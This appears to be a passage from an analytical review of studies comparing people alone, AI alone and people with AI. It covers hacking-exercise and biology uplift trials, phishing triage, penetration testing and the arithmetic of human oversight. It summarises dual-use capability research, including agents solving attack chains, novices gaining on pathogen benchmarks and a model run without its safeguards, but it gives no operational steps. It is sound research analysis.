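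Direct tests on larger programs suggest that size was a serious obstacle for models of the same generation but is becoming less of one. Spence and colleagues wrote 19 private programs averaging about 17,000 lines and compiled them into 262 versions, many with protections against analysis. The standard version of GPT-5.5 solved all eight versions of a separate 1,100-line test program but only 3.8% of the full set. The newer GPT-6 Astra solved 82.3% of the versions for which it gave a gradable answer, but it gave gradable answers for only 181 of the 262, largely because its safeguards against misuse made it refuse. Such refusals would be a practical problem for a defender examining real malware. When its developer ran it without those safeguards or a spending limit, it solved 88% on a single attempt. Spence and colleagues did not test analysts on these programs, with or without AI.

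## Uplift trials on hacking exercises and biology questions

Some of the largest uplift trials measure how much AI could help people do harm. The participants are volunteers, and most are not experts, because the main worry is that AI could give non-experts the skills to do harm. These trials are relevant here because some of the same tasks have also been given to an AI working alone.

### RAND's trial with the chatbots of 2025

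The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, commissioned the research organisation RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants, run from September 2025 to January 2026. Participants were either novices or technical people who were not expert attackers. Half could use chatbots based on leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

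The exercises formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that together made up a complete attack on a practice system. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. On the harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI, even though they had eight hours. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

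The 18-point gain is uncertain because the groups were small. If half of the participants were novices, about 40 novices had AI and 40 did not. The margin of error would then be roughly 20 points either way, so the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 40 points. The gap between 18 and 5 is even less certain, because both figures have wide margins. Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence that novices gained more as limited.

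Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, rather than helping equally at every stage. Novices who completed a challenge finished 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but neither result was statistically significant. Because these figures cover only people who finished, they would understate how much time AI saved if it helped some weaker participants finish slowly.

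Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured what people could get from the chatbots with these safeguards in place, which may be less than the models could do.

### The same exercises with an agent

Four of the same researchers later gave the exercises to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's newer Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Sperisen and colleagues report that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total model fees. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge. A person supervised the agent lightly, to deal with processes that had stopped responding.

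Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is a reasonable inference from such simple prompts, but the researchers ran the agent themselves instead of giving it to a new group of novices. A novice might stop the agent too early or steer it away from a good approach. The repeat therefore gives a standalone score (A) for a 2026 agent, while the original trial gives scores for people without AI (H) and with 2025 chatbots (T).

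The reported times and costs may also be somewhat too low, because in at least one case a model saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had already made on the same target. This doesn't undermine the main result, since the agents still did the work between them.

A perfect score on these exercises doesn't mean that Claude Code can solve every hacking exercise. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 web challenges covering 14 types of vulnerability, and it solved 19. Agents that the researchers designed for the task did about as well and struggled with the same kinds of challenge. Also, nobody tried to detect or stop the attacks on RAND's practice systems. Sperisen and colleagues argue that future tests need active defenders, because exercises of this kind may soon be too easy to distinguish between models.

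### Three changes between the two studies

It is tempting to read the two studies as proof that people hold AI back. But three things changed between them.

| | Original trial | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Person's role | Directed the work and carried it out | Gave a simple prompt and dealt with stalled processes |
| Models | Leading models of 2025 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Form of the AI | Chatbot | Agent that runs commands itself |

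Because all three changed together, the two studies can't isolate the effect of any one. Other evidence gives some idea of how much each might matter.

Newer models probably account for a good part of the improvement. AISI tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete alone with a given reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that the horizon for security tasks, at 80% reliability, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have slightly more than tripled between August 2025 and April 2026, the dates that RAND gives for the two sets of models. A model that could only just manage an expert's one-hour task would manage a three-hour one, which could easily turn failures into successes on the harder chains. But the estimate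 is for models working alone, so it doesn't show how much further novices would have got by using the newer models in a chat window.

Agents could already do a lot with 2025 models. In the student hacking contest, Claude Code running on Opus 4.1 earned 3,500 of 7,700 points. RAND's participants could also use Opus 4.1, but only as a chatbot. Their exercises were different, so this result doesn't show how the agent would have done on them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024, with the same kind of model, the best scaffolds raised average success on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40% over a basic scaffold, though the gap later narrowed. That comparison is between two kinds of agent, and moving from a chatbot to an agent may make a bigger difference.

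The effect of the person's role is the hardest to isolate, because researchers can't remove the person without also giving the model tools. But they can keep the person and add the tools by asking novices to direct an agent.

Two more tests would therefore answer most of the question. Running Opus 4.1 in Claude Code on RAND's exercises would show how much the newer models added, and it should cost little. Giving novices Claude Code with Opus 4.6 would show whether their involvement lowers the agent's score. Until those tests are run, the difference between the two studies doesn't count as a shortfall in the sense used here. It still matters to defenders, because attackers may be running agents rather than consulting chatbots.

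### Novices, experts and models on biology questions

A study of biology questions comes closer to comparing an AI alone with people using the same AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with only the internet, novices who also had language models, experts without language models, and models alone. Few studies include all four groups. "In silico" means that the tasks took place entirely on a computer, and "dual-use" means that the knowledge could be used for legitimate research or for harm.

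The study had 57 participants. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a technical background and could program. Most did a single long coding or design task, either with or without AI. Participants with AI could switch freely between models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, with time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours.

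Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, after adjustment for differences between people and questions. The paper's abstract describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), where odds are right answers divided by wrong ones. Accuracy itself rose about 3.5-fold, which is still a large uplift.

Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. On a test about working with human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts scored 31.0%. On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. Experts scored higher than novices with AI on a molecular biology test, 32.5% to 25.3%. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 minutes on these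 three tests, so some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time.

On most of the benchmarks with results for models alone, the best model scored higher than the novices who had AI.

| Benchmark | Novices with AI | Models alone | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) | 23.9 |
| LAB-Bench, on practical biology research | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) | 18.3 |
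| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | −0.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on expert knowledge | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | −6.7 |

Using the best model's score overstates the shortfall, because participants didn't know in advance which model would do best. Their most-used model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received only a third of their messages. The average across models better estimates what a novice would have scored by picking one at random and copying its answers. On the pathogen test, novices with AI matched that average, so their realised share was about 100%.

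In other ways, the conditions favoured the novices. The models answered the written questions from a single prompt without worked examples, whereas the novices had at least an hour and a half, could search the web and could compare several models' answers. Given those advantages, the shortfall of 24 points in molecular biology is striking. However, on this test and the pathogen test, a correct answer had to identify every true statement in a list, so a novice who changed one item in a model's correct answer lost the whole mark.

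Humanity's Last Exam was the clearest case of novices with AI beating the models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a back-and-forth conversation with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions, but the evidence for this is very thin. The study used only 18 of the exam's questions, with one participant on each. The novices' 27.8% was five correct answers, and the best model's 21.1% would be about four. The researchers stopped collecting answers early because some participants had found the exam's questions posted in full online, and one answer found that way would be enough to explain the novices' lead.

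The long virology task is also a poor basis for comparison. Novices scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given all the novices the key scientific paper, which left less for the AI to add. They also accidentally omitted part of the instructions from the novices' version. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and scoring each refusal as zero lowered the average for models alone.

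Zhang and colleagues estimate from the novices' written notes that 83% of those with AI tried to check its answers. They also report that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and suggest that relying too little on the models may partly explain the shortfall. But the study did not assign anyone to defer more or less, so those who deferred more may have done better for other reasons, such as choosing better models or asking clearer questions. Novices with AI who reported complete confidence were correct only about 45% of the time.

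Motivation could matter too. Most of the people who answered the written questions earned an hourly wage with no reward for correct answers, which gave them little reason to cheat and perhaps little reason to persist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives can dramatically affect participants' performance. A determined attacker might work harder than these novices did.

### From written answers to laboratory work

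Other research also finds a large benefit on written biology tasks. AISI reports that non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory plan had 4.7 times the odds (2.8 to 7.9) of producing a feasible one as people who had only the internet. But people who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish uplift in knowledge from uplift in practical skill.

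The largest public trial of practical skill found little benefit from access to language models. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups.

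The main outcome was whether participants completed a sequence of three tasks modelled on the work needed to make a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. Success rates on the individual tasks did not differ significantly either. AI came closest to showing a clear benefit in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it.

Nine successes are too few to rule out a substantial effect. For the main outcome, the confidence interval runs from a success rate with AI about a quarter of the rate without it to one 2.6 times as high. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

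Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. As in RAND's trial, many people made progress without finishing, so a modest benefit would barely show up in the completion rates.

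The laboratory trial is still worth comparing with the study of written questions, because both used leading models from mid-2025. AI multiplied novices' accuracy on the written questions by about 3.5. The laboratory trial's combined estimate is well below that, with an upper limit of 2.6. The participants and tasks differed, so the gap doesn't show exactly how much of the benefit is lost in moving from a computer to a laboratory. But it is a good reason not to assume that a large gain on written tasks will carry over to physical ones.

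Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why strong benchmark results did not carry over to practical work. First, experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. Practical skills may also be easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Second, participants may not have used the models as well as they could have, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image. However, heavier users of AI were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so using it more might not have helped. The models also made mistakes, and on one task they often recommended the wrong materials.

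The laboratory trial has no score for the AI alone, because a chatbot can't handle laboratory equipment. Scores on written benchmarks can't substitute for one, since they come from different tasks.

The Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues had more encouraging results but only ten participants. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed a three-day laboratory task, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI had completed it and either two or three without it, because the paper's individual counts don't match its stated total. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The researchers describe the results as consistent with an uplift in practical skill, but say the study is too small to establish one.

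The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that AI systems are helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. AISI has studied how people use models in real laboratories, and says in its report that it hopes to release more of those results. The published odds of 4.7 are for writing a plan, so they can't support the government's broader statement by themselves.

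## Defender studies that leave out one of the comparisons

Most studies of AI in security work measure only two of the three scores. Some don't test the AI alone, and others don't test people working with it. Two studies of phishing and intrusion detection report all three, but both have weaknesses.

### An agent for access-policy administrators

Organisations use conditional access policies to control who can sign in and under what conditions. For example, a policy might require a second proof of identity from anyone using an unfamiliar device. A missing policy can let an attacker in. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) tested an agent that helps administrators manage these policies. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes the agent.

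The researchers recruited 162 administrators through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and 129 of them had more than three years' experience. They randomly assigned 79 to receive the agent's suggestions and 83 to work without the agent. Everyone did the same four tasks in a simulated small organisation, each scored out of 1.

| Task | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two overlapping policies | 0.44 | 0.60 |
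| Find missing standard policies | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan the gradual rollout of a policy | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Add new users to the right policies | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Total | 1.80 | 2.66 |

The total was 48% higher with the agent. Administrators with the agent finished in about 40 minutes, compared with 62 minutes for the others, a saving of 35%. The researchers report a saving of 43% because they estimated how long the unassisted administrators would have needed to match the assisted group's accuracy. That estimate assumes that extra time makes people more accurate, but the slower administrators may have been more careful to begin with.

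Both groups could search the web and use other AI tools, so the trial measures only what this agent added to those.

The trial has no score for the agent alone, although one would have been easy to get. The agent makes suggestions for all four tasks and can draft new policies for an administrator to approve. On the merging task, the researchers graded administrators with the same method that Microsoft uses to grade the agent in live operations. Without the agent's own score, the trial shows that administrators did better with its suggestions, but not whether they would have done better still by accepting all of them.

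Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) has the same gap. It compares analysts investigating simulated security alerts with and without a platform made by Dropzone AI, and finds that the platform made them faster and more accurate. Dropzone AI (2025) reports 148 participants and calls the study independent, although the company was a partner in it.

Even the uplift is hard to measure in live operations. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an assistant that gathered evidence and drafted reports for analysts in a security operations centre, where staff monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. Because the analysts decided when to use it, any difference between assisted and unassisted cases could reflect which analysts used the assistant, and on which alerts.

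### A planned trial of vulnerability patching

A developer can repair a security flaw badly without noticing. The program may pass all its tests while an attacker can still exploit the flaw in a slightly different way. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful or Harmful?*, call this a "fake fix" and suspect that language models make it more common. Their June protocol describes a trial in which 60 freelance developers will each repair two Python programs by hand and two with a chat assistant, with 30 minutes for each. Hidden tests will check whether the flaw is gone.

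In a pilot, eight PhD students made 16 repairs with the assistant and 16 without it. Eight of the assisted repairs and seven of the unassisted ones passed every test. The students produced two fake fixes without the assistant and none with it, the opposite of what the researchers expected, but these numbers are far too small to settle the question. The protocol was published before the main trial began.

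The planned trial doesn't score the model alone either. Biolo and colleagues acknowledge that when a participant fails with the assistant, the researchers can't easily tell whether the model gave a bad answer or the participant asked the wrong question. Running each model alone on the same programs would help separate the two, and the hidden tests could grade the results automatically. The trial offers small, free models, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so it won't show what developers could do with a leading model.

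### Professional penetration testers and ARTEMIS

Penetration testers attack an organisation's systems with its permission, so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten professionals and several agents test a live university network of about 8,000 computers and other devices. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, which has a supervisor that assigns work to other agents and a separate component that tries to reproduce each finding before reporting it.

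Each professional received $2,000 and could do up to ten hours of active work. The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS for 16 hours but counted only the first ten hours. Findings earned points for their severity and for the technical skill they required.

| Tester | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
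| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| Third-best professional | 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, though it would have come third on the number of valid findings alone. The paper's abstract compares a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version, which used GPT-5, came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour.

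The ranking is only a rough guide because it rests on ten professionals and one scored run of each version. Lin and colleagues say the sample was too small for meaningful statistical tests. The university's IT staff also knew about the exercise and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The models date from 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

No professional worked with ARTEMIS, so the study can't show how much it would help one. The combination could work well, since each side found flaws that the other missed. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool. ARTEMIS missed it because the agent struggled with graphical interfaces. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that no professional got into. The professionals' browsers wouldn't load its outdated login page, but ARTEMIS connected from the command line.

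But almost any two testers would find more flaws than one tester would. The ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them, and most of these appeared in only one or two people's findings. A fair test of ARTEMIS as an assistant would therefore compare a professional using ARTEMIS with two professionals working together, as well as with ARTEMIS alone. It would also count the time the professional spends checking ARTEMIS's false reports.

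The researchers did run one test that resembles human help. They chose four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed and had it try again with anything from detailed hints to almost none. It found each flaw at least once, but succeeded in only 8 of 20 attempts. This suggests ARTEMIS could often exploit a flaw once somebody told it where to look. But the people giving the hints already knew the answers, which a professional on a real job would not.

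### NeuroGrid's mixed category

NeuroGrid was a 72-hour online hacking contest with 36 challenges, run by the training company Hack The Box in November 2025. The company's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents that attempted at least one challenge. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5% of each group. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

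The figure of 3.2 exaggerates the typical gap. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and averaged them, so a challenge that 2% of AI teams and 0.5% of human teams solved would count as a fourfold advantage. Many of the human teams may also have barely tried, since 54% of them solved nothing, compared with about 27% of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the average solve rate was 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7. The comparison of the top 5% excludes idle teams, but it includes only about six AI teams and 48 human ones.

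Teams also chose their own category. People who can build or run a hacking agent may be better at security than the average entrant, which could explain part of the AI teams' lead. The report's method note doesn't mention any check that human-only teams avoided AI. The effect on speed is also unclear. The report describes AI teams as 43% faster across all teams that solved a challenge, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as slightly slower.

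Another difficulty is that the AI category mixed people assisted by AI with agents working almost alone. Hack The Box describes the category's teams as having a "human in the loop". But 0ca (2025), whose agent came fifth in the category, reports in *Neurogrid CTF* solving nothing by hand. 0ca started the agent and prompted it to try something else when it gave up. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), who built the winning agent, describe it in *Cybersecurity AI* as needing minimal intervention.

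The AI teams' results therefore mix T and A in unknown proportions, which undermines the report's conclusion that "Human-AI hybrid models win" at every level of skill. To test that conclusion, the organiser would have to compare the teams whose members steered the agent with those whose members only started it.

In a 2026 contest for company security teams, 17 of the top 25 had registered an account for an AI agent. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* points out that this doesn't prove agents caused the teams' success. Agent accounts earned only 4.6% of all points, although people could have used AI before submitting answers from their own accounts.

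### A phishing trial with all three scores

The most informative defender study is another Microsoft trial. Employees of large companies report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, and most turn out to be harmless. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent that sorts these reports. In the trial, 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported.

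Fifty-two analysts worked without the agent. Another 56 saw its verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged as malicious listed first. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order but did not know that an agent had sorted them. This third group allowed Bono to separate the value of the sorting from that of the explanations.

The agent made no mistakes on the original 93 emails. To see how analysts would handle errors, Bono reversed some of its verdicts and attached plausible justifications. Each analyst's 25 emails included five attacks. The agent appeared to catch four of them, miss one and raise one false alarm, which is close to the accuracy Microsoft measures on large samples.

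The scores below are F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of attacks caught) with precision (the share of alarms that are real). A perfect score is 1.

| Agent's accuracy | H | T | A | Shortfall | Realised share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.53 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 85% |
| With planted errors | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 89% |

The assisted scores assume that analysts review only the emails the agent flags and that the company accepts the agent's verdict on the rest, which is how the product works. The analysts in the trial reviewed all 25 emails, so Bono calculated these scores by combining their decisions on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others.

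The uplift is large, but much of it comes from the agent clearing harmless emails without human review. The second row is the better test of what the analysts added, because nobody could improve on an agent that makes no errors. The analysts dismissed 46% of the agent's false alarms, but also 12% of the real attacks it had flagged. Their review raised precision from 0.80 to 0.88 and lowered recall from 0.80 to 0.70.

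For every 50 emails, the analysts' review removed about one false alarm and let through about one more real attack, on average. The trial gave analysts four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, because a missed attack harms a company much more than a false alarm does. By that scoring, the analysts' review made the result slightly worse than the agent's verdicts alone. Bono doesn't report a statistical test of this difference, and it could be due to chance.

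Bono argues that having analysts review the emails the agent clears is of little use, because they tend to agree with it. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the planted attacks it had cleared, compared with 17% for those without it. They still caught the other 54%, but they also wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless emails. Under the trial's scoring, the extra attacks caught and the extra false alarms roughly cancel out, before counting the analysts' time. A company that gives a missed attack more weight than the scoring does might reasonably want some of the cleared emails reviewed.

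Real misses would probably be harder to catch than the planted ones. The agent had originally recognised every planted attack, so those emails contained signs that at least one system could detect. The analyst may also miss an email that the agent really misses.

The unassisted score of 0.53 may also be unfairly low, because F1 penalises the false alarms that the analysts' pay encouraged. They earned four points for an attack and one for a harmless email, so their best strategy was to flag anything with more than a 20% chance of being malicious. The unassisted analysts caught 79% of attacks, about the same as the agent with planted errors, but most of their alarms were false. The agent's perfect record rests on only 11 malicious emails, which is compatible with a true recall as low as about 76%.

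### Non-experts with older models

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) also reports all three scores, but its participants were not security professionals. In one task, 34 people judged whether emails were phishing, with and without help from Llama 2, a small model from 2023. In the other, 24 people with a computing background looked for intrusions in records of network traffic, with and without help from GPT-4.

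| Task | H | T | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Network intrusions | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

On both tasks, people with the model had a higher F1 score than people alone or the model alone, which fits the definition of complementarity. The conversations offer some support for this, since participants on the phishing task corrected a wrong answer after good advice 14 times and abandoned a right answer after bad advice only three times.

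One different answer could change the scores for the models alone a lot, however, because the study used only six emails and four traffic records. Llama 2 recognised all three phishing emails but wrongly flagged two of the three legitimate ones. If it had got one of those two right, its score would have been 0.86, higher than that of the people it was helping. On the intrusion task, everyone worked alone first and then with GPT-4 on different records, so practice or easier records could explain some of the improvement.

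### How a missing score can mislead

The table shows which scores each study provides.

| Study | Task | H | T | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono and colleagues | Access policies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Alert investigation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Biolo and colleagues | Patching | Pilot only | Pilot only | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Penetration testing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hack The Box | Hacking challenges | Yes | Mixed with A | Mixed with T |
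| Bono | Phishing triage | Yes | Partly calculated | Yes, and with planted errors |
| Tariq and colleagues | Phishing and intrusions | Yes | Yes | Yes, on ten items |

On the access-policy task, where the agent helped most, administrators' F1 score for finding missing policies rose from 0.15 to 0.46. If the agent's own list of missing policies would have scored 0.90, the administrators achieved only 41% of the possible improvement, and their employer should find out why they rejected so many good suggestions. If the agent's list would have scored 0.40, the administrators improved on it, and their review is worth keeping.

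An employer that used the agent's list without review would gain 0.44 in the first case and lose 0.06 in the second, but the published results would be the same in both. Grading the agent's own list for the simulated organisation would show which case is closer to the truth.

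## Why assisted people fall short of the model

Outside security, many experiments report scores for people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 of them into one estimate in a meta-analysis. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

### How common the shortfall is

The experiments measured different outcomes, from diagnostic accuracy to the quality of written text, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' g. It is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

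| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted people against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Assisted people against the better of people and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

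The last row matters most to anyone using a strong model. In those experiments, people gained 0.74 from the AI's help and still finished 0.54 below it. Both figures are larger than those for weaker AIs. Taken at face value, these averages imply a realised share of a little under 60%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Another, simpler reason may be that people nearly always had the final say. They could ignore a weak assistant and do as well as they would have alone, but to match a strong one they would have had to give up their own judgement. The meta-analysis doesn't test either explanation.

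In decision tasks, people chose from fixed options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The small gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 of the 370 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The researchers suspect that creation mixes work that needs human insight with routine work that an AI can take over. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a later study, fits this pattern. In it, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care. An estimated 85% of ratings were high for AI drafts that physicians had revised, compared with 65% for physicians' own texts and 53% for unrevised AI texts. It may also have helped that the physicians working alone were at least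 as good as the AI.

The meta-analysis is a poor guide to any particular team, because results varied across experiments far more than chance would explain. It also includes little work with modern language models, because it covers only experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Its average is slightly too pessimistic because it compared each team with whichever scored higher in the same experiment, the people alone or the AI alone. When those two scores are close, the higher one is often higher partly by luck. This bias would lower both figures in the last two rows, so it can't explain the contrast between them.

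A 2025 review of 52 studies, quoted in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which attributes the review to Liu and colleagues, adds that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, also found that clinicians using a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

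*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies, most of which reported benefits from working with AI. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently, and clinicians who do better with AI than without it may still do worse than the AI alone.

### The break-even condition

A little algebra shows why people find it hard to improve on a good model. Suppose the AI is right with probability a, and a person sees each answer and makes the final decision. The person overrides right answers at rate o and turns wrong answers into right ones at rate c. The assisted score is then

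T = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

The first term counts the right answers that the person leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong answers that the person corrects. The AI alone scores a. The person therefore improves on it only if (1 − a)c is greater than a × o, which is the same as

c / o > a / (1 − a)

| AI's accuracy | Required ratio of c to o | Highest tolerable o if people correct half of the AI's errors |
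|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 92% | 11.5 | 4.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

As an AI system becomes more accurate, its users have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to override by mistake. A person who corrects half the errors of a 60% accurate system can wrongly override a third of its right answers and still match the accuracy of the system alone. If the system is 99% accurate, a person who corrects half its errors can wrongly override only about one right answer in 200.

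Suppose analysts classify 100 security alerts. Alone, they get 76 right, while the AI gets 92. Both are right on 72 alerts, only the AI on 20, only the analysts on 4, and neither on 4. The analysts then see the AI's answers and choose the correct answer for three-quarters of the 24 alerts that only one of them got right. They accept 15 of the AI's 20 correct answers and keep 3 of their own 4. Their score is now 72 + 15 + 3 = 90, which is 14 more than they got alone but 2 fewer than they would have got by copying the AI.

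Campagner and colleagues define appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's right answers, and rejecting its wrong ones, more often than not. They prove that such reliance guarantees complementarity only if further conditions hold. These analysts met this reasonable definition of reliance, but they had 20 chances to lose a point and only 4 to gain one.

Bono's phishing trial provides real values for the formula. About 80% of the emails the agent flagged in the version with planted errors were real attacks, so to break even, the analysts had to dismiss false alarms at 4 times the rate they dismissed real attacks. They dismissed 46% of the false alarms and 12% of the real attacks, a ratio of 3.8, which is just short of breaking even. If a missed attack counts four times as much as a false alarm, as in the trial's scoring, the required ratio rises to 16.

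How often people override an AI is, by itself, a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They score 100% if they override only its errors and correct them all, but 33% if they override only its right answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore distinguishes between the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell its good advice from its bad advice.

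The formula treats every answer as right or wrong and every error as equally serious, so it can't be applied directly to GPT-4's 92% in the diagnostic trial, which is a share of points. It also uses average rates, although people may readily correct obvious errors but rarely subtle ones. If a better model's remaining errors are mostly subtle, c will fall as a rises, and beating the model will be even harder than the table suggests.

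It also assumes that the person sees the same answers that the AI gives when it works alone. If poor prompts or weaker tools reduce the accuracy of the answers the person receives to a′, the shortfall has two parts:

A − T = (A − a′) + [a′o − (1 − a′)c]

The first part of the loss occurs before the person reads an answer, and the part in square brackets occurs afterwards. For example, if the AI scores 92% alone but 80% with the person's prompts, someone who copies every answer still scores 12 points below the AI alone, and training them to trust the AI would not help.

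### Why people override right answers

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. It is less clear that expertise affects the final result, because participant type made no significant difference in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

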